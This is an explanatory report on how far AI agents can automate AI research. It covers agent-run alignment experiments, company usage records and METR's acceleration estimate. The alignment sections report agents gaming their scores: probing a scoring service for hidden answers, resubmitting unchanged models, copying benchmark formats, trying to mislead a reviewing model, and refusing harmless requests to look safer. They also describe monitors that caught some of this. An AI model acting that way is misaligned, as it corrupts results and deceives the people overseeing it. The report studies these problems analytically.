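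Some members of the core team are known for thinking that runaway self-improvement in AI is unlikely soon. This may have influenced which questions they chose and what they noticed in the logs. They recruited coauthors with other views, recorded the disagreements and published most of their materials. But they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN question because the original paper was still unpublished. Outsiders can therefore fully check only the Personas run. AI as Normal Technology expresses interest in adding "adversarial collaborators" to the core team for future evaluations.

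The scaffold is perhaps the most serious technical worry. A commenter on Normal Tech, which published the team's essay, argued that the experiment tested the OpenClaw scaffold as much as the model, since a scaffold can help an agent track its goals, divide its time and decide when its work is good enough. The team agreed that models and scaffolds need to be evaluated together and pointed to the similar failures in Codex. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news report, mentions an outside expert who thinks stricter controls would solve some of the problems. Eight of the twelve collaborators had said that a better scaffold might rescue a moderately failed run, and three more were sure it would.

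The bug in OpenClaw forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The team doubts that this affected the results, because the run with more resets didn't produce a noticeably better or worse paper. But two runs on different questions are weak evidence, and the lost memory could easily have contributed to the agent forgetting instructions.

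On the other hand, a similar setup with the older Opus 4.6 had already built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the project cost about $1,000, but development took only 45 minutes and accounted for just $25 of that. So OpenClaw can support an agent through a long practical job. It may still be a poor scaffold for research, where an agent has to remember why it rejected an idea and notice when it should reconsider.

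The model probably matters as well. Two pilot runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off produced papers so poor that the team didn't ask the authors to review them. With extra-high reasoning, the literature reviews and the writing improved, but the papers still failed in the same ways. The team couldn't run the main experiment on Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

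Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers with improved scaffolds, and MINT Research reports that the team intends to run some kind of new evaluation every month or two. As of early October 2026, the team doesn't appear to have published any shadow evaluations of the newer Claude models. Opus 5 and Fable 5 were much more careful experimenters than Opus 4.8 on the NanoGPT speedrun, but that task gave them a clear score to guide them, and nobody has yet shown that they are as careful without one.

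## Alignment research turned into a score

People can help agents with open-ended research by creating a score where none exists. They choose a number to measure progress on an open problem, hide the right answers from the agents, and let them raise the number however they can. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme have tried this twice on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The agents beat the human results both times, although neither comparison was on equal terms.

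### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems much more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they have a small model label training examples, with many mistakes, and train a larger model on those labels. The open problem is how to train the larger model so that it doesn't just copy the small model's mistakes.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

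PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student and teacher terms are the two models' accuracies on test questions. The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 75% right has a PGR of 0.75.

In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a total of about 800 hours over five days. They proposed methods, trained models, shared their findings and code, and submitted predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

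One of their simpler methods trained the larger model first on the half of the examples its teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68. A more elaborate method scored 0.93, partly by rewarding the larger model for giving the same judgement when the two replies swapped places. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here, because each training run took less than two hours.

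The comparison with humans is uneven, though, because Wen and colleagues only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. At eight hours a day, two people would have put in 112 hours over the week, about a seventh of the agents' time. The 0.97 is also probably somewhat too high, because the agents saw their test scores after every attempt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of the search.

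Results on other tasks are better evidence. The team applied two of the finished methods to judging mathematical answers and computer code, changing only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the larger model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

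The team tried one method at production scale, training Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical post it was a statistical technique for correcting doubtful labels, and it had scored only 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the best method would have worked. The team also suspects that it used too crude a way of eliciting Sonnet 4's existing knowledge. Still, it concludes that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they started with.

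### Raising the number without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it told the larger model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. On code, agents wrote tests and ran each program to see whether it worked. These methods are sensible ways to get right answers, but they defeat the purpose because the teacher stands in for people supervising a system they can't check. A method that bypasses the teacher doesn't show how those people should supervise the system.

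Some agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring service by changing their prediction on one question, submitting again and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. On a test with 500 questions and a ceiling 20 percentage points above the teacher, one corrected answer would raise accuracy by 0.2 points and the PGR by 0.01. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

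No one on the team had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. Harder test questions in mathematics and code didn't expose the shortcuts, because the same patterns held there. The team disqualified the entries it caught and ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to exploit. It recommends testing finished methods on entirely new datasets.

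### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier agent from the fellowship programme that reduced failures such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a similar idea on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, and prompt injection (where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document it is processing).

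For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model with room to improve and three to five sets of test questions, mostly from public benchmarks. The new training is scored on each set by the share of the gap it closes between the model's original result and a perfect one. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it is zero if even one set shows no improvement.

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent described its method in a short paper, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and posted the result for the other agents. The set-up blocked some of the earlier tricks. Agents handed in trained models instead of predictions, so they couldn't recover answers by changing one prediction at a time. Another AI model read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or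 copied a stronger model's behaviour.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and submitted 30 covering seven of the failures. The study team implemented and scored the proposals. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. A proposal that took the full eight hours cost $1,200 at the researchers' hourly rate. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the chips.

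Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. The scoring made a single attempt especially risky, since one benchmark that failed to improve would cancel the gains on the others. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the checks on general ability and scored above zero. A short trial run might have exposed some of these problems.

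The deception results suggest that much of the agents' advantage came from trial and error. Six researchers' proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, compared with 85% for the agents, but Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of the best human one. Both methods centered on training the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. A fairer test would have scored each agent's first proposal, or let the researchers run experiments too.

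### How much of the gain was real

Some agents cheated in this study as well. A monitor that read the records afterwards caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed some, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

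Honest gains on the benchmarks didn't always mean safer behaviour elsewhere. The team also used Petri, an auditing tool, to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 improvise conversations that might provoke bad behaviour and grade them from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' rankings lowered this to 5.4, and the winning method, at 5.7, was no better given the noise. On prompt injection, the middling method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Improving on the benchmarks may have stopped making the models safer elsewhere by the middle of the rankings, or these small models may already have been about as safe as they could get.

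The best method for every failure also lowered the model's score for following instructions, and for five of the failures the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Anthropic's summary nevertheless says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". The drops passed the check because, with only 200 test questions, it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

In two runs on larger models, each lasting a week, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once. The easiest way to make a model look safer was to have it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had expected this and set a limit in advance. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission got 48.0 but broke the limit, while the best acceptable one got 21.6. Without the limit, the search would have selected a less helpful model, and the apparent progress would have been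 more than twice as large.

The most practically relevant trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agent closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But it had spent those hours optimising for this audit, which covers only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

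### What people still supplied

| | Weak teacher, strong student | Ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A stand-in for people supervising stronger AI | Ten known failures, each in a model that shows it |
| Metric | Performance gap recovered | Share of the safety gap closed |
| Held-out tests | Different chat data, then mathematics and code | An unseen benchmark, audits and larger models |
| Starting directions | A different vague suggestion for each agent | None in the main runs, though agents read published research |
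| Interpretation | Which high scores were shortcuts, and why the production trial failed | What the gains imply for real use, and what the human comparison is worth |

A lot of this work was tedious. Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty in the coding task, so that a model couldn't guess from the difficulty alone whether an answer was right. Chen's team read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark to check that it measured the intended behaviour.

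The choice of tests largely determined whether the results were useful. When Chen's team gave agents only one prompt-injection benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two others it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. The gains from three similar experiments on jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with something harmful) also mostly failed to carry over. The agents in these experiments were equally able, but people had given them a worse target.

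The evidence on starting directions is mixed. In the first study, agents without separate suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score, well short of 0.97. In the second, 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal did about as well as 30 that didn't. But all 60 runs began with a survey of published research, and in the main runs on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used a single published technique. So the agents didn't need new advice on these well-studied failures, but they relied on ideas people had already worked out.

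Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. That seems right for problems like these two. People still have to make some of the hardest judgements, and agents can very quickly exhaust the usefulness of a bad evaluation.

### Which problems can become a score

Kirgis and colleagues class the weak-to-strong study as a verifiable task, although it started from an open problem. The researchers could convert the problem because they already had the right answers and could hide them. In the situation they care about, nobody would have those answers or be able to calculate the ceiling or the PGR. People would have to decide whether a method that worked on checkable questions would also work on uncheckable ones, which is much of the original problem. Anthropic hopes that better methods could eventually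 train agents to judge vaguer research tasks, but that also depends on methods carrying over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this difficulty occurs throughout alignment research. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and then judge what the results imply. They think human judgement on such questions is often systematically wrong, and that training agents to win human approval would concentrate the agents' errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

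Known failures are much better suited to scoring than unknown ones, because someone has to notice a failure before anyone can write a benchmark for it. A search for new kinds of failure therefore fails if agents only improve scores on the old ones. Chen and colleagues propose, as future work, training models to predict new failures and automatically turning a few examples of a failure into a test.

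Deciding whether a system is safe overall is also hard to reduce to a score, because different pieces of evidence may share flaws. Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time, but if they share a blind spot, the figure could be as high as 10%. The individual results don't show which is the case. In the ten-failures study, Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating and graded the audits, so shared blind spots are a real possibility.

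Many research questions can be only partly turned into a score. In the shadow evaluations, researchers could have scored the alarm for TabPFN on hidden datasets that had changed naturally, and agents could probably have improved it by trial and error. But no such score would settle whether a useful signal exists anywhere inside the model. The Personas agent turned its question into a number, but only by using the circular word count that its reviewers criticised.

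Restating a problem as a number also doesn't reduce the time and compute needed to measure it. Both studies used small models and short training runs for most of their work, so agents could make hundreds of attempts. Chen's team expects that some harder failures will appear only when agents work for days, and that researchers will need many such runs to observe them reliably. Alignment researchers would then, like the imaginary training team, have a clear metric that takes too much time and compute to use often.

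## What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

In every test described so far, researchers chose a task and prepared it for agents. OpenAI and Anthropic keep records of the everyday work their employees give to agents, and both published some of these records in 2026. The records cover a much wider range of research than any benchmark, but each company decides what to publish, and AI models did much of the grading.

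### How OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agent computing a day, at the prices customers pay, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Before June, the organisation's agents ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, roughly as if each person kept one agent running day and night. This figure counts only running time, so eight hours spent on a dead end count as much as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug.

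To see what the agents were doing, OpenAI sorted the text they wrote by the six stages in Epoch AI's list of research tasks.

| Stage | What it covers | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | High-level planning is a minimal fraction of agents' output |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | More use than in January |
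| Build | Code and datasets | Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and has grown since |
| Run | Training runs, tests, hardware and serving | A notable increase in monitoring runs |
| Analyse | Experiments, models and outside work | More use, but people still judge which results to pursue |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | More use than in January |

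Agents also give much more technical help than they did in January. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post less in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. This is fairly good evidence that agents have taken over some troubleshooting, because it is based on what people stopped doing rather than on how much text agents produced.

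The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. But OpenAI has only tracked this since January 2025, and its compute supply grew a lot over the same period, so agents may not have caused most of the increase.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose across the groups. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish small corrections from decisions that kept the task from failing.

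The results also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which was sensible because the classifier would otherwise have had to guess. But open-ended tasks are probably the most likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the success rates mostly describe work that is easier to check.

OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The success rates are compatible with this claim, because the definition allows people to choose the task and steer the agent.

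The technology writer Ramez Naam drew a more modest conclusion from the same results. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's tasks stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. This may seem odd if agents were getting better at tasks of most lengths.

Both can be true if agents improved mainly on longer tasks. Suppose that in January their 50% horizon was one hour, and their success rate fell with task length according to METR's formula with β = 1 (using natural logarithms). Their 80% horizon would then be 15 minutes. Suppose that by July their 50% horizon had risen to four hours but β had dropped to 0.5, so that success fell more gradually with task length. Their 80% horizon would still be 15 minutes, but their success rate on two-hour tasks would have risen from 33% to 59%.

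These numbers are invented, but four hours is also the low end of Greenblatt's estimate for random internal tasks at AI companies. An agent like this would be useful for long tasks if someone checked its work, but it couldn't safely do them unsupervised. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

### Anthropic's code and coding sessions

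According to Anthropic, Claude's share of the lines merged into the company's production code passed 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little too low, because the company's system for tracking authorship misses some of Claude's work, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

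Neither percentage measures who decided what the code should do. If an engineer spends a day working out the right design and Claude then writes all the code, 100% of the lines are counted as Claude's.

The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though they don't all agree. Human review has also become a bottleneck because there is so much new code.

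Anthropic also grades its employees' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. A separate Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

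Anthropic's results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counts a task as successful even if someone had to intervene, whereas Anthropic doesn't count sessions that needed corrections as successes. The judge is also a model from the same family as the agent, so it may share the agent's blind spots. It can tell whether the user complained during the session, for example, but perhaps not whether the solution caused trouble a month later.

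Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem is the upgrade that crashed training jobs, where Claude could quickly test each guess. The agents that wrote the two papers Kirgis and colleagues' experts rejected had no quick way to test their work, so those rejections don't necessarily contradict the 76%.

### Can Claude choose a better next step?

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement more directly. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour that delayed an investigation. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

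Anthropic acknowledges that this comparison favors the models, because it deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

If we take 64% for decisions researchers were about to get wrong and 20% for those they were about to get right, Claude would do better overall only if the first kind made up more than about two-thirds of all decisions. That seems unlikely for skilled researchers. The improvement between models is still encouraging evidence that their judgement is getting better. The results also suggest that today's models could be useful as a second opinion when a researcher suspects an investigation is off course.

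### Epoch AI's task list and the automation index

Benchmark scores and counts of lines of code can rise for years without showing which parts of a researcher's job are still left to people. This is partly why Epoch AI compiled its list of more than sixty research tasks. The list divides each of the six stages into smaller areas and then into specific tasks. Running experiments, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users.

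Epoch AI estimated how much current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large parts of the task while a person directs it closely and puts the pieces together. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and has asked AI researchers to correct them.

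Anthropic applied this scale to its own work in September 2026 and called the result the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" (level 4) 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at level 5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 model-development tasks drawn from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted the tasks into 542 categories at different levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude investigated how people did each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then chose the rating.

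This comes much closer to measuring real research than a coding benchmark does, but the rise from under 1% to 26% could reflect only a modest change in how people work. If AI's contribution grows steadily until a quarter of tasks move from just below level 4 to just above it, the share that Claude leads jumps by 25 percentage points. The tasks that moved could also be the least important ones.

In a level 4 task, a person still corrects the agent and approves its work. So Claude could lead a large share of Anthropic's tasks even if people intervened in them about as often as they do at OpenAI. The companies seem to have handed much of the execution to AI, but they still decide which tasks to do and when a result is good enough.

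### What employees report about their own productivity

The simplest way to find out how much agents help is to ask the people who use them, but the answers vary widely.

| Who answered | Question | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in METR's survey, published in May 2026 | How much has AI changed the value of your work? | 1.4 to 2 times |
| The same participants | How much has it changed your speed? | 3 times |
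| 130 Anthropic research staff, March 2026 | How much more do you produce with Mythos Preview than with no AI? | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff in informal polls, October 2026 | How productive are you with the best internal model? | About 12 times |

The first two answers came from the same people, who evidently thought AI sped up their work much more than it raised the work's value. METR (2026) had expected this. For instance, someone might use an agent to make a set of charts in a tenth of the time, but make many more charts than anyone needs. Participants estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

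Anthropic asked about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of this extra work. It still thinks the real gain in March was somewhat less than fourfold, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The 12-fold figure, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is double the figure staff gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

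METR has twice warned against relying on such answers from Anthropic. When METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of the company's February risk report, it concluded that the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample, the wording, and earlier research in which people gave poorly calibrated answers to similar questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also considers the October polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

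### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

A more demanding test is whether AI has doubled the rate at which a company's models improve. Anthropic first has to estimate how much faster its models are improving, then how much of the acceleration is due to AI rather than other causes, such as more compute. It also has to judge whether the faster pace will last, since a single strong model can make a trend look steeper than it is.

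Anthropic's published estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have moved towards a factor of two. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the document was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

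In September, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in that card and at about 1.7 times in the card for the later model Haiku 5.5.

METR published an outside estimate on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, which METR did mostly to analyse data.

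METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that progress on well-defined tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

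METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI's share of the 0.9 increase would be about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7, assuming that the different causes simply add up. So METR's central figures are compatible with Anthropic's September finding, even though the headline of a twofold acceleration seems to contradict it. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because METR also had data on newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

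The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable methods of analysis. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

The estimated speedup also depends on when the change began. When Anthropic analysed the trend after Mythos Preview, it found that progress had sped up about 1.9 times if the change began with Opus 4.5, but 4.3 times if it began with Opus 4.6, the next major release. With so few models after the change, one unusually good release can greatly alter the slope.

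The index also measures tasks that are easy to check. Infobae says METR acknowledges that this could overstate the real improvement. It says METR also acknowledges that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. If agents have improved faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones, as the earlier cases suggest, doubled progress on the index may mean much less than doubled progress in research ability.

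Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to verify, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, without listing which, and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis. He also mentions METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

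Ajeya Cotra of METR has concluded that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. The difference between 1.7 and 2 can therefore matter in practice, although the evidence is far too uncertain to tell them apart.

### How the figures fit together

A company can have an eightfold rise in code, a fourfold rise in reported output and a less than twofold acceleration at the same time. For example, if a team spends no more time choosing experiments and interpreting results, and each 1% increase in code raises its useful output by a third of a percent, then producing eight times as much code doubles its useful output.

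The company's progress also depends on compute. If every 1% increase in useful research work speeds up progress by half a percent, and compute grows no faster than before, doubling the work makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. A researcher on the team may still report that she works four times as fast, because she is thinking of the tasks she gives to agents, not the meetings, decisions and waiting in between.

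The fractions in this example are made up, and the true ones could be higher. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much merged code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual Anthropic researchers achieve. His estimate is for individuals, who could achieve well over twice as much while the company's models improve less than twice as fast.

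Some of the extra output is also work that no one would have paid a person to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic counts this among work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The fixes were useful, but probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, or someone would have done them already.

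More recent figures suggest that human attention is a major limit on agents. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic found that by August its interactive agents were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them. But agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for someone to respond. If the sixfold figure includes that waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per human hour. Setting up, directing and supervising AI took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026.

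NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer from the same study who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Some of these requests are probably routine approvals that better tools could remove. Others may involve decisions that determine the value of the research. If a company removed people from those decisions, it could produce much more work without making faster progress.

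### Which measurements would help outsiders

Epoch AI's task list is an outside standard, but Anthropic used it to grade its own work, and OpenAI used it only to sort what its agents wrote. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026), which came out before either company published those figures, proposed 14 metrics for tracking how much of their AI research companies have automated, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics range from experiments and staff surveys to records of spending and incidents. The companies have since published partial versions of several.

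| Proposed metric | What it could reveal | What the companies have published |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people now mostly choose, check and supervise | Anthropic: supervision and similar work rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Whether AI is replacing some of them | Anthropic: junior staff fell from 21% to 14% of technical employees |
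| How companies use their compute | Whether more of it goes to running agents | Anthropic: about 6% of AI R&D compute went to safety work in one week of July |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | How much supervision agents need | Anthropic: a monitor blocked about one in 47,000 agent decisions in August |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still control the direction of research | OpenAI: a statement that people decide, without figures |

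Most of these figures are only partial evidence on the question. The blocked decisions, for example, may not have been attempts at subversion. The number of researchers is also ambiguous evidence, because Anthropic tripled in size over the past year while its share of junior staff fell. A company may want more researchers if they become more productive.

Another metric is the share of AI R&D spending that goes to compute. A rising share could mean that agents are replacing people or that the company is training larger models. Chan and colleagues recommend combining several metrics because each has weaknesses of this kind. If compute's share rose while time-tracking showed researchers leaving most experiments to agents, the evidence of automation would be much stronger.

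Researchers would probably learn the most about open-ended work from Chan and colleagues' proposal to compare people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone did as well as the mixed teams at building an experiment but much worse at choosing one, researchers could measure how much human judgement adds. Neither company's published records measure this. Such trials are expensive because they need skilled researchers and a way to grade their choices. Chan and colleagues also point out that current evaluations mostly cover software engineering, so someone would first have to create good tests of choosing and prioritising ideas.

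Companies may not want to publish everything. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals, while independent groups estimate others from public sources. Even complete records could miss some progress if they tracked only today's list of tasks. Epoch AI notes that future systems might make progress by routes that don't resemble human research. For instance, agents that share results directly may never need to write a memo, so automating that task would reveal little about how close they were to doing research without people.

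## How much the slow part delays the whole

How much the slow work delays everything else depends on how far a research team can substitute other work for it. A team with mediocre ideas can test more of them, and a team that is short of chips can think harder about which tests to run. Amdahl's law doesn't account for such substitution because it assumes a fixed mix of work.

### When one kind of work can replace another

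Economists often combine two inputs with this formula:

R = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)Y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here R is research output, X is the work AI has automated, and Y is the work it hasn't. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much X matters, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is 1, the inputs add up, so enough of X can make up for any shortage of Y. Replacement gets harder as ρ falls, and at very large negative values the scarcer input alone determines the output. Amdahl's law is the case where ρ is −1.

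When ρ is negative, output has an upper limit, however much automated work is done. As X grows, aX^ρ shrinks towards zero, so with Y fixed at 1, output approaches (1 − a)^(1/ρ). The table gives both inputs a weight of one half and starts from X = Y = 1, where output is also 1.

| ρ | Output when X is 2 | When X is 10 | When X is 100 | When X is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
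| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0 (where R = X^a × Y^(1 − a)) | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

Forecasts depend on ρ because the last column varies so much. If Y stays the same, research can never go more than twice as fast when ρ is −1, but it could go up to 32 times as fast when ρ is −0.2. The two values are very hard to tell apart when AI has only doubled the automated work, since output is then 1.33 in one case and 1.40 in the other. Data from the early years of automation may therefore fit both about equally well. Getting close to the higher ceilings also takes enormous increases in X. With ρ at −0.2, even a millionfold increase multiplies output by only about 24.

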